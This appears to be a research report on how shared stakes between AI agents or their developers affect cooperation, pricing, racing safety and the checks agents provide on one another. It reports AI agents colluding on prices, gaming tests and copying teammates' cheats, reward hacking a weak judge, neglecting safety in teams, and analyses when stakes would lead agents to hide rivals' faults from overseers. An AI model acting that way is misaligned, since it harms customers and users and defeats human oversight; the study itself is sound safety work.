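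Copies of one model do not always behave alike, either. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran all the firms, which differed in size. The larger firms held back their output. The smallest increased its own, on the grounds that it was too small to break up the arrangement, and made more than twice its Nash profit.

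## When do mutual stakes make agents cooperate for the better?

In the markets described so far, stakes that softened competition helped sellers and raised prices for their customers. But some rivalry benefits nobody, as when fishing fleets empty the sea they all depend on or factories foul the river they all draw water from. If each rival cared about the others' results, they might all end up better off without harming customers. Researchers have tested this on learning agents, much simpler than language models, that hold shares in one another's rewards.

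### Shares in a prisoner's dilemma

*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects can each cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. If both cooperate, each loses 1 point, and if both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that defects loses 1 point less than if it had cooperated, and the other loses 2 more. Both therefore defect and lose 4 points in total, when they would have lost only 2 by cooperating.

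Now suppose each agent holds a share α of the other's reward and keeps 1 − α of its own. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating brings −1 and defecting brings −3α, which is the agent's share of the other's loss. If the other agent defects, cooperating brings −3(1 − α) and defecting brings −2. Cooperating is better in both cases, and is therefore the dominant choice, if α is more than one third.

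| Share held in the other agent | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only this agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 25% | −1 | −2.25 | −0.75 | −2 |
| One third | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 50% | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

Kölle and colleagues work out only the 50% case, but their payoffs imply a threshold at a reward share of one third. That share gives a profit weight of one half, the same threshold as in the game Tewolde and colleagues used. If the agents' companies held each other's shares instead, with circulating payouts, each would need more than 50% of the other. With a one-sided stake, only the holder would ever have a reason to cooperate, and the other agent would keep defecting.

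The researchers then trained pairs of agents on five versions of the game. Both agents learned to defect when there was no sharing, and to cooperate when the game always split the rewards equally. They also learned to cooperate in two versions that let them trade shares as they played. With shares in blocks of 50%, they drifted into defecting first and took a long time to learn to cooperate. With blocks of 10%, cooperation seemed to hold when each agent had about 60% of the other's reward, far more than the threshold requires.

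The remaining version failed. In each round, an agent chose both whether to cooperate and whether to share, and the game split the rewards only if both agents chose to share. An agent could therefore keep the whole gain by defecting and refusing to share. Kölle and colleagues call this the dominant choice. That is slightly too strong, because against a partner that defects and shares, an agent gets −1.5 if it cooperates and shares but −2 if it defects and refuses to share. Still, mutual defection without sharing is the only outcome in which neither agent could gain by changing its own choice.

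The trading versions probably succeeded because a trade needed both agents' consent, so an agent could not take back its own reward just before defecting. If so, mutual stakes would produce cooperation only if they were hard to withdraw from, and the same would be true of softening competition.

Kölle and colleagues also used a clean-up game, in which agents earn a point for each apple they pick. As waste builds up in a river on the other side of the map, apples grow more slowly. An agent can clear the waste only by standing in the river, where there are no apples, so it earns nothing by cleaning. Two agents with no shares in each other collected very little. When the game split all rewards equally, the agent that started near the river cleaned it and the other picked apples.

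The same division of labour appeared when the agents settled their shares in an opening step and had to keep them for the rest of the game. Either agent could refuse to share at the start, but could not back out later on seeing a chance to exploit the other. Their joint reward reached only about 11 points, and it was unclear whether it would stay there. Two agents also divided the work under a competing method, in which agents learn to give each other incentives. With three agents, that method produced no clear strategy, but when three agents had shares instead, one learned to clean. With neither shares nor incentives, none of the three did.

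### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) turned the threshold into a general measure. A game's self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep, with the rest going to the others, while it is still in each agent's interest to cooperate. A high level means that agents need only a small share in one another's rewards to cooperate. In the game above, the level is two thirds.

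The level falls as more agents join. Suppose that an agent still loses 1 point by cooperating and gives the others 2 points in total, split equally among them. The level for n agents is then 2/(n + 1), by the formula that Willis and colleagues derive.

| Agents | Most of its own reward each can keep | Share each holds in every other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% |
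| 10 | 18% | 9% |

In every row, each agent's profit weight on each of the others is one half, the weight that makes cooperation worthwhile. Reaching that weight takes more shared ownership as the number of agents grows. With ten agents, each would have to give away 82% of what it earns.

Agents need to exchange fewer shares to sustain cooperation if each gives shares only to the agents whose actions affect it. In a ring where each agent's cooperation helps only one neighbour, it is enough for each agent to give a third of its reward to the neighbour it depends on, however many agents there are. An agent that deals with all the others, as a coordinator handing out work might, can't keep more of its reward this way, because it has to give each of them a reason to cooperate.

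These formulas require a full table of payoffs, which few real tasks have. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training agents in games with many steps. They first let the agents learn selfish habits, then made them share more and more, and looked for the point where the group did about as well as it ever would.

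In one game, seven agents picked apples from patches that grew back only if the agents left some fruit. Up to four selfish agents kept the patches alive, but five or more stripped them bare. The seven agents collected 295 apples on average when each kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. In a seven-agent version of the clean-up game, the estimated threshold for cooperation was between 25% and 29% of own reward kept. One agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others picked.

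These levels correspond to profit weights of roughly 0.33 to 0.4 for the apple patches and 0.4 to 0.5 for the river. Google's stake in Anthropic implies a weight of only about 0.13, so stakes of the size that now exist between AI developers would not have been enough in either game. In a third game, with mushrooms in place of apples, sharing slightly reduced the total. Eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone made more of them grow, so even selfish agents gained from eating them, and there was no conflict between individual and shared interests for a stake to resolve.

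The method also assumes that agents can make binding agreements and value the same currency equally, and it works only if they are willing to sign. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. With the payoffs that Willis and colleagues use, a driver who expects the other to swerve earns 4 by driving straight but only 3 under a sharing agreement, so that driver has no reason to sign one.

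More recently, *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested payments for particular actions. Two agents took turns deciding whether to help each other, where helping took 1 from the helper's reward and added 100 to the other's. Neither learned to help without payments, but with them each helped on all ten of its turns. However, the contract obliged an agent to help once it received the money, so the agents learned only to pay for help. Because helping took so little from the helper, mutual reward shares of 1% would also have made it worthwhile.

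### Research that rivals can copy

Economists have made a similar case for shared ownership among companies. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something often helps its competitors, because they copy part of the discovery. The firm doesn't profit from their gains, so it spends too little on research. If it owned part of those competitors, it would share in the gains. But a firm with lower costs also takes customers from its rivals, and owning a stake in them gives it a reason not to.

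Which effect is stronger depends on the spillover, the fraction of a firm's cost saving that its rival gets for free. López and Vives (2017), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, find that more shared ownership reduces both research and output when spillovers are low. At intermediate levels it increases research but still reduces output, and at high levels it increases both.

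A hypothetical market shows all three. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 300 − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs 200 to make before any research. To lower its unit cost by x, a firm must spend 0.75x² on research. The table compares firms that ignore each other's profit with firms that give it a weight of one third, which is the weight that mutual reward shares of 25% produce.

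| Spillover | Cost saving x from each firm's research, without stakes | With stakes | Price without stakes | Price with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 214 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 200 | 208 |
| 0.9 | 38.5 | 51.4 | 185 | 181 |

In this market, stakes increase research once the spillover exceeds one third, but they lower prices only once it exceeds about 0.82. Between those levels, they raise both research and prices. López and Vives likewise find that the case for shared ownership is much weaker when judged by what buyers gain. They also find that spillovers usually have to be larger for shared ownership to be beneficial when there are fewer competitors, which counts against stakes among the few companies building the most advanced AI models.

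The evidence from companies fits the theory, but it shows little about cause and effect. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, studied listed US firms from 1985 to 2015. They used patents to measure how similar two firms' technologies were, and the firms' own business descriptions to compare their products. IBM and Intel, for example, used related technologies but sold mostly different things, while IBM and Apple were close in both.

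Common ownership was associated with more innovation among firms with similar technology and less among firms that sold similar products. The association was positive for about half the firms and negative for the other half. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used the same BlackRock takeover as the airline study. They found limited evidence that common ownership led to more or better patents among firms with similar technology, but none that it raised research spending. They found no robust evidence that it reduced innovation among direct competitors.

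Both effects can occur together. Ederer and Tecu describe a study of European manufacturers by Gibbon and Schain in which common ownership increased both markups and the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They also offer another interpretation of the finding that venture capital funds withheld money from lagging drug startups, because the study that reported it also suggests that common ownership made innovation more efficient. Closing a startup's project saved money if it duplicated another startup's work, but left patients with one less choice if it would have produced a competing drug.

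None of this research involves AI agents. Spillovers between them could be large, since one agent's solution to a programming problem may end up in public code that its rivals read. An agent rewarded only for its own results would have no reason to publish such a solution, but it would have one if it held a stake in the agents that might use it.

### Taking fewer risks in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, but the winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

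Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader can take 0.2 more care than the other team and still tie. If the leader takes care s, the trailing team can win only by taking slightly less care than s − 0.2. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.2 to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The trailing team therefore overtakes if s is more than 0.2/e, so the leader must keep s at or below that level to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be as careful as possible.

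Stakes would work like a reduction in enmity. If the teams are otherwise indifferent to each other's success, a profit weight of κ is equivalent to an enmity of 1 − κ. If each team held a 25% share of the other's reward, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 70%, and with shares of one third it would fall to 60%. Only the trailing team's stake matters in this example, because that team decides whether to overtake by cutting corners. A leader's stake in its follower would not change the pressure on the leader.

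This benefit could matter far more than a few percent added to prices, but it is predicted by a model, and there is no evidence that stakes have made any AI developer more careful. In the same model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, so a stake that let its holder see the rival's progress could cancel part of the gain.

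### Who else the rivalry affects

In all these cases, a stake changes behaviour in the same way, whether the result is good or bad for other people. Suppose an act of restraint lowers an agent's profit by d, raises its rival's profit by c, and brings everyone else a benefit of t, which may be negative. If the agent puts a weight of κ on its rival's profit, it will hold back when κc > d. Society gains only if c − d + t > 0, but the stake gives the agent no reason to consider t.

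The price cut by the delivery firm Red fits this pattern. Giving it up costs Red $5 million and saves Blue $8 million, so from the firms' point of view this is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual stakes would help them escape it. But customers would lose the cheaper deliveries, which would normally be worth more to them than the firms' combined gain of $3 million. The profit weight of one half that resolves Kölle's game would raise the price in the earlier two-seller market from 33 to about 43.

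The experiments with learning agents could not have revealed this kind of harm. Kölle and Willis both measure success by adding up the agents' rewards, so a successful cartel would count as successful cooperation. Their games include no customers who buy the apples, and the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma leave out the prosecutor, who would prefer the suspects to confess.

Mutual stakes do good when the rivalry harms outsiders, as a race to build AI would if it caused an accident, or when it wastes resources without benefiting them. They do harm when outsiders gain more from the rivalry than the rivals lose by it.

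Many real rivalries both harm and benefit outsiders. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange shares of their fishing profits, so that each has a reason to leave more fish in the sea. But the same exchange would also give each nation a reason to catch less than a healthy stock allows, because scarcity raises the price for all of them. People who eat fish would benefit from the healthier stock but lose out if nations held back their catch to raise prices.

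Outsiders can benefit when a new firm enters a market, even though it pays again for equipment that its competitors already have. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) find that stakes that discourage entry usually do harm, because too few firms enter and those in the market compete less. The main exception is an industry with large economies of scale, where a few big producers have much lower costs than many small ones. AI development may be such an industry, since a model costs a great deal to train and little to copy. Even there, the savings would have to outweigh what users lose when fewer developers compete for them.

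A narrower shared stake could avoid part of the problem. Two warehouse agents that compete for customers but use the same loading bay could share only the cost of delays there. Each would then have a reason to keep the bay clear for the other, but very little reason to stop undercutting the other's prices.

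## Would mutual stakes weaken the checks agents provide on one another?

In Kölle's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects stay silent when each holds a share of more than one third in the other's reward. That defeats the prosecutor, whose offer of a lighter sentence for confessing works only if each suspect can gain at the other's expense.

Several proposals for supervising AI agents rely on the same kind of rivalry. A principal who can't tell whether one agent's work is sound can reward a second agent for finding flaws in it. If the second agent earns part of what the first earns, the reward has to exceed what the second agent loses on its stake by reporting a flaw. The prosecutor could likewise respond by offering more for a confession. Confessing gains a suspect 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so an extra reward of 1 point would make the gain equal to the loss. Each suspect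 would then need a share of more than half of the other's reward to stay silent.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether stakes make AI agents less willing to expose one another. The effect on each check therefore has to be inferred from the agents' incentives and compared with experiments on agents that had no stakes.

### Reporting a rival's faults

Suppose agent A finds a fault in agent B's work. Reporting it earns A a bounty b, costs A an amount c in time and trouble, and costs B an amount L in lost business. If A holds a stake α in B, it gains from reporting only if

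b > αL + c

Suppose agent A can earn a bounty of 10 by reporting agent B, at a cost of 2 to A and a loss of 100 to B. Silence is more profitable for A if its stake in B is above 8%. If each agent holds a share of the other's rewards, A also gives up part of the bounty, and the threshold falls to about 7.4%. This rule follows from the definition of a stake and assumes that A takes its stake into account and can estimate B's loss.

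Harm to B's users affects A's decision only if it adds to B's loss. If the bounty is fixed at 8, A reports minor faults and hides serious ones, because its share of B's loss from a serious fault would exceed the bounty. With a 2% stake, A hides faults that would cost B more than 400, and with a 25% stake, it hides those that would cost B more than 32. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit because of the same conflict. A bounty that grew with the damage would work better. If A received 10% of whatever B lost, a 5% stake would not stop it from reporting a serious fault.

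Competitors also have a reason to report even without a bounty, because they will win some of the customers B loses. If A gains 20% of what B loses, the limit in the example rises from 8% to 28%. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, would profit from exposing a fault there if it gained more than 14.6% of what Anthropic lost. But a scandal can also put customers off AI agents in general. If exposing B cost A more than 8 in lost business, A would stay silent even without a stake in B.

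### Arguing before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the agents advise someone on where to go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport, because each agent had a reason to raise whatever the other had left out.

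The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a first test, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later tests with language models have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single agent argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Weaker AI judges mostly benefited less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically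 significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler format, in which one agent solves a programming or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees. Debate helped the judge in three of five model pairings, mainly by making it less likely to accept wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added almost no benefit.

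A stake might seem bound to ruin such a contest, but it need not. Debate is normally zero-sum, meaning that one agent gains exactly what the other loses. If a verdict is worth u to A, it is worth −u to B. With a profit weight of κ on B, A then maximises

u − κu = (1 − κ)u

As long as the weight κ is below 1, the stake doesn't change which argument is best for A, but it makes winning worth less. At κ = 1, A is indifferent to who wins.

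A small stake in a rival can stop an agent from reporting the rival's fault, but not from pointing it out in a zero-sum debate. An agent benefits from exposing its rival when its own gain is more than κ times the rival's loss, where κ is the weight it places on the rival's payoff. In the bounty example, A gains 8 after costs and B loses 100, so any κ above 0.08 is enough to stop A from reporting. In a zero-sum debate, the gain equals the loss, so A benefits from exposing B unless κ reaches 1, the point at which A values B's payoff as much as its own.

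But finding flaws takes effort, and a critic puts in less effort for a smaller prize. Suppose the chance of winning rises in proportion to effort and the cost of effort rises with its square. The best level of effort is then proportional to the prize, so it falls by the fraction κ. With a weight of one third, a critic that would have found 90% of flaws finds only 60%. Reward shares can have a larger effect. If each agent gives the other 25% of its reward but bears the full cost of its own effort, effort falls by half.

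The judge may not lose as much as these figures suggest, because an agent defending a false answer would also put less effort into making it convincing. And if an agent's objective ignores the computing time it uses, it has no reason to try less hard for a smaller prize, so the stake may not change its effort. But the condition that Elasky and colleagues found suggests that even a modest drop in effort could matter a lot if it left the critic no better than the judge at spotting mistakes.

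Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a good score. The researchers then added a critic, which received a reward of 1 − r when the solver received r. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it.

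The solver and the critic were the same model with different prompts, which is a closer tie than any shareholding. The contest still worked because their rewards were opposed. A profit weight of κ would change the critic's objective to (1 − κ)(1 − r) plus a constant, again the same contest with a smaller prize. Some training methods rescale rewards, so a smaller prize might make no difference. But the contest needed careful balancing even without mutual stakes. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long ones.

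Mutual stakes become much more dangerous when both agents can win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debaters whose rewards are not zero-sum may have a reason to keep quiet about each other's faults. Rewards could take this form if a client hired both agents whenever their answers looked good and dismissed both when the debate was inconclusive. Irving and colleagues also worry that an agent could hack the system that runs the debate so that both agents always win. They expect the other agent to expose the hack to win the debate, but an agent that gained more from the hack than from an honest win would have no reason to expose it.

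The rules of a debate can make honesty more robust. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which following the rules honestly is each agent's best strategy, whatever the other does. Under an earlier protocol, an honest agent could always beat a dishonest one, but the winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on the dishonest agent's strategy. If the rewards are zero-sum, a profit weight below 1 would leave the honest strategy best under the newer rules, but under the earlier ones an agent with less to gain from winning might not search hard enough for the right reply. These effects of mutual stakes are inferences, since the newer protocol was not designed with stakes in mind.

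Some researchers think the rivalry itself is a problem. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes debaters that misrepresented evidence and made overconfident claims, and proposes that they work together to fill gaps and find weaknesses on both sides. However, sharing a goal of informing the judge is different from sharing profits, because two agents rewarded for reducing the judge's uncertainty have a reason to reveal a flaw, while two that share the proceeds of a sale may have a reason to hide it.

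### Offering the user an alternative

A second agent can protect a user even if the two agents never argue and neither is fully on the user's side. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who consults several AI models, each backed by a different drug company. Each model aims to help the patient but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies have a model, these biases cancel out and the models' aims average to exactly what the doctor wants.

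Their theorem extends this idea. Utility here is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good an outcome is for someone. The theorem assumes that some weighted average of the agents' utilities, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's utility for every possible outcome. The weights cannot be negative. In equilibrium, when no agent can gain by changing how it talks to the user, the user loses at most 2ε compared with having one perfectly aligned agent. This holds either if the user consults all the agents and a perfectly aligned agent could have revealed the best action, or if the user tries them all and then picks one.

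The proof uses a hypothetical switch in which one of the agents starts behaving like a perfectly aligned one. In equilibrium, no agent gains by doing this, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise. That average is almost the same as the user's utility, so the user could not gain much from the switch and must already be doing nearly as well as with an aligned agent.

Collina and colleagues tested whether real models come close to meeting the condition. They asked a language model to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, then created 100 imperfect versions of it by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average of the 100 had an error about 52% lower than that of the best single version. When they repeated the test with people's ratings of films, the error was about 71% lower. On the film ratings, a simple average did worse than the best single version, so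 the weights matter. They also simulated small markets and found that users did better as more agents competed, with much of the gain often coming from the second agent.

Mutual stakes make agents more alike, which could weaken this protection. Suppose two agents each have utility equal to their own earnings. Without stakes, the theorem covers any user whose utility is a weighted average of theirs, with anything from 0 to 1 of the weight on the first agent. With mutual reward shares of 30%, each agent's utility is 70% its own earnings and 30% the other's. Any weighted average of these new utilities puts between 0.3 and 0.7 of the weight on the first agent's earnings, so the theorem covers a narrower range of users. If the agents' companies instead hold 30% of each other and payouts circulate, the range is about 0.23 to 0.77.

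This calculation follows from the theorem's condition, though Collina and colleagues do not discuss stakes. They point out that the weights need not sum to one, but this doesn't widen the range, because rescaling the weights leaves their proportions unchanged.

Users outside the range lose only part of the guarantee. For a user whose utility is 90% the first agent's and 10% the second's, reward shares of 30% mean that the best remaining combination can differ from the user's utility by up to about 0.14. The most the user could lose therefore rises from zero to about 0.29. The actual loss could be much smaller, and users in the simulated markets usually did better than the theorem guarantees.

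Users near the middle of the range keep the full guarantee, and each agent becomes more trustworthy on its own. If two drug companies' models held shares in each other's reward, part of each model's reward would depend on the other sponsor's sales. Each model's bias towards its own sponsor would fall by 60% with shares of 30%, and disappear with shares of 50%.

A courtroom example from the same paper shows why competition matters and how stakes could help. A defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 points for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer's payoffs are the reverse. If each lawyer acts as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, the defence lawyer reveals only part of the truth, and the judge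 averages 1.67 points. If they respond to each other, the theorem guarantees the judge the full 2.

Now suppose each lawyer also receives a share of the other's reward. With these payoffs, once that share exceeds one third, the prosecutor prefers to see an innocent defendant acquitted, and the defence lawyer prefers to see a guilty one convicted. The two suspects stop confessing above the same threshold. But the lawyers' interests add up to the judge's, so sharing rewards brings them closer to what the judge wants, while the suspects' combined interests leave out the prosecutor's.

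Stakes between commercial agents may or may not weaken the checks they provide on one another. If both agents profit when users spend more than they need to, no weighted average of their utilities matches the user's, and sharing profits would not change that. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), which extends the theory to many users, includes the condition that each provider's utility is roughly a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with no negative weights. Stakes would not break this condition, because adding a fraction of another such provider's utility gives another sum of the same kind.

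### Winning the rival's customers

In the model of Collina and colleagues, agents' payoffs depend on what the user does and not on being chosen, but commercial agents also earn money when users choose them. Suppose a developer can fix a common mistake at a cost of 6, and the improvement brings in 10 of profit, all from a rival's customers. Without a stake in the rival, the developer gains 4. If a stake leads it to put a weight above 0.4 on the rival's profit, it does better to leave the mistake alone. If the rival lost only 5, because half of the extra profit came from people who had not used either agent, the weight would have to exceed 0.8. This calculation assumes that customers notice the improvement. If they don't, the developer has little reason to make it, with or without a stake.

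### When linked agents watch each other more closely

Economists have also argued that linking people's rewards can lead them to monitor each other better. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1990), Hal Varian pointed out that workers or borrowers often know more about one another than their employer or bank does. Group lending uses this knowledge. If everyone in a small group loses access to credit when one member defaults, each has a reason to choose reliable partners and make sure they repay.

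Whether the employer or bank benefits depends on what the linked people can see. Holmström and Milgrom's *Regulating Trade Among Agents* (1990) studies workers who make private deals with each other. If the workers see only the same results as their employer, such deals spread the risk of a bad outcome and weaken each worker's reason to try hard. If they can observe each other's effort and make agreements about it, the employer can benefit. Itoh's *Coalitions, Incentives, and Risk Sharing* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion. AI agents may be able to inspect each other's code and records more fully than human colleagues can, which would favour linking them. But the case for linking is weaker when the same chance events affect both workers, because the employer can then learn more by comparing them. This might often be true of agents built on the same model.

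*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) describes how a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence. The supervisor can hide what they find but can't fake it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker can offer the supervisor a share of that money to stay silent. The employer then has to pay the supervisor more to reveal the evidence than the worker would pay to keep it hidden. A stake in the worker's earnings can have the same effect as a bribe without any offer or agreement, because revealing the evidence would lower the value of the supervisor's stake.

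A stake in another agent gives its owner a reason to prevent that agent's failures and also a reason to hide them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agent B's work contains a fault that would cost B 100, and agent A could find it and get it fixed quietly. If A owns 25% of B, inspecting the work saves A 2.5 on average, so A will spend up to that much on inspection. Without a stake, A would spend only up to 0.8, because its only reason to inspect is a 10% chance of a bounty worth 8 after the cost of reporting. But if the fault has already harmed users and reporting it would cost B 100, A loses 25 as a part-owner by reporting it and gains only 8 from the bounty.

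The chance that someone else will discover the fault can reverse this. Suppose B loses 100 if A reports the fault now and 300 if an outsider exposes it later. If the chance of discovery is one in two, B loses 150 on average when A stays silent, so a stake in B gives A an additional reason to report. If the chance is only one in ten, B loses 30 on average, and the stake gives A a reason to stay silent. The average loss is the same either way when the chance is one in three. Linked agents would therefore be more likely to report each other's faults if an unconnected agent or a person might also find them.

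### How well the checks work without stakes

Agents that share a goal may not watch each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Teams left more sepsis cases untreated. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6.

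The agents had no conflicting interests, yet those in teams were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to others. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in a second task, which involved recommending news articles. All the models came from Anthropic.

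Having the coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the authority to change anyone's code, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. These results count against the hope that linked agents will monitor each other simply because they all benefit from a good result. They don't test the economists' argument directly, since Srinivasan and colleagues did not pay the agents or link their rewards.

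Agents can also learn misconduct from one another without profiting from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats cheated anyway. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

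The share of agents copying a cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. A single reviewer that approved a cheat to protect its stake could therefore encourage other agents to cheat too.

Warnings from honest agents had a larger effect, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. If stakes had kept both honest agents silent, the number that cheated would have risen from 2 to 61, or to 12 if only one had been silent.

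## How could the stakes and their effects be detected?

When an agent gives no warning about a rival, its user can't tell whether the agent found nothing wrong or kept quiet to protect a stake in that rival. An auditor would have to find out which agents have a claim on another's earnings, and then show that the claim changes what they do. Each step needs its own evidence, because an agent may ignore a large stake that appears in a public filing, and agents with no stake charged well above the competitive price in the pricing experiments.

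### Finding the stakes

For companies, the search starts with ownership records. Ederer and Tecu point out that much of the US research relies on institutional investors' filings, which leave out other kinds of owners. They cite a study by Amel-Zadeh, Kasperk and Schmalz that added the filings of company insiders and holders of large blocks of shares. In 10% to 20% of firms, the largest shareholders included a dominant insider, activist or non-financial owner. Leaving such owners out can make the ties between firms look stronger or weaker than they are. Many AI start-ups are private, and private companies publish much less about their owners.

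An auditor who lacks one record can overlook a whole chain of ownership. In the earlier example, Red owned 30% of Green and Green owned 40% of Blue. An auditor who missed Green's stake in Blue would give Red a weight of zero on Blue instead of 0.12.

Miscounting the owners can matter even more. Suppose one person receives half of agent A's earnings through one account and half of agent B's through another, while many small holders share the rest. A's calculated weight on B is zero if the auditor takes the accounts for two people, but nearly 1 if the auditor knows that they belong to one. *A Unified Theory of Ownership Concentration, Overlap, and Dependence* (Noguer i Alonso and Tasitsiomi, 2026) proves a related result about a measure of how far investors' portfolios depart from the market as a whole. It shows that counting two investors as one changes the measure unless those two have identical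 portfolios.

No share register records who holds stakes in AI agents, and an auditor first has to establish which agent is which. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed identifiers that would show which agents took part in an interaction, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Later proposals add more information. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes an identifier that would link an agent's operator, software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) combines fingerprints of the model and its behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a link to a responsible human. Neither proposal includes who receives a share of the agent's earnings, so these identifiers would help an auditor match a known stake to an agent but wouldn't reveal an unknown one.

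Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish thin identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human, from thick identity, which separates one agent from another by its lasting goals. An auditor looking for stakes needs both, because a stake may belong to the company behind an agent or exist only in the agent's own objective. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property in its own name, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. If it bought a stake in a rival, the stake would at least have an owner on record.

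Existing registries are far from this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains, and counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by May 2026. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents. But the wallet that receives a registration does not always belong to the agent's operator. One platform's account received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on.

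Public blockchains let an auditor trace payments. Xiong and colleagues looked for hidden links among the accounts that rate agents by checking who first sent funds to each account. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of a group with a common source of funds. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around the ban by funding a new wallet and rating from it.

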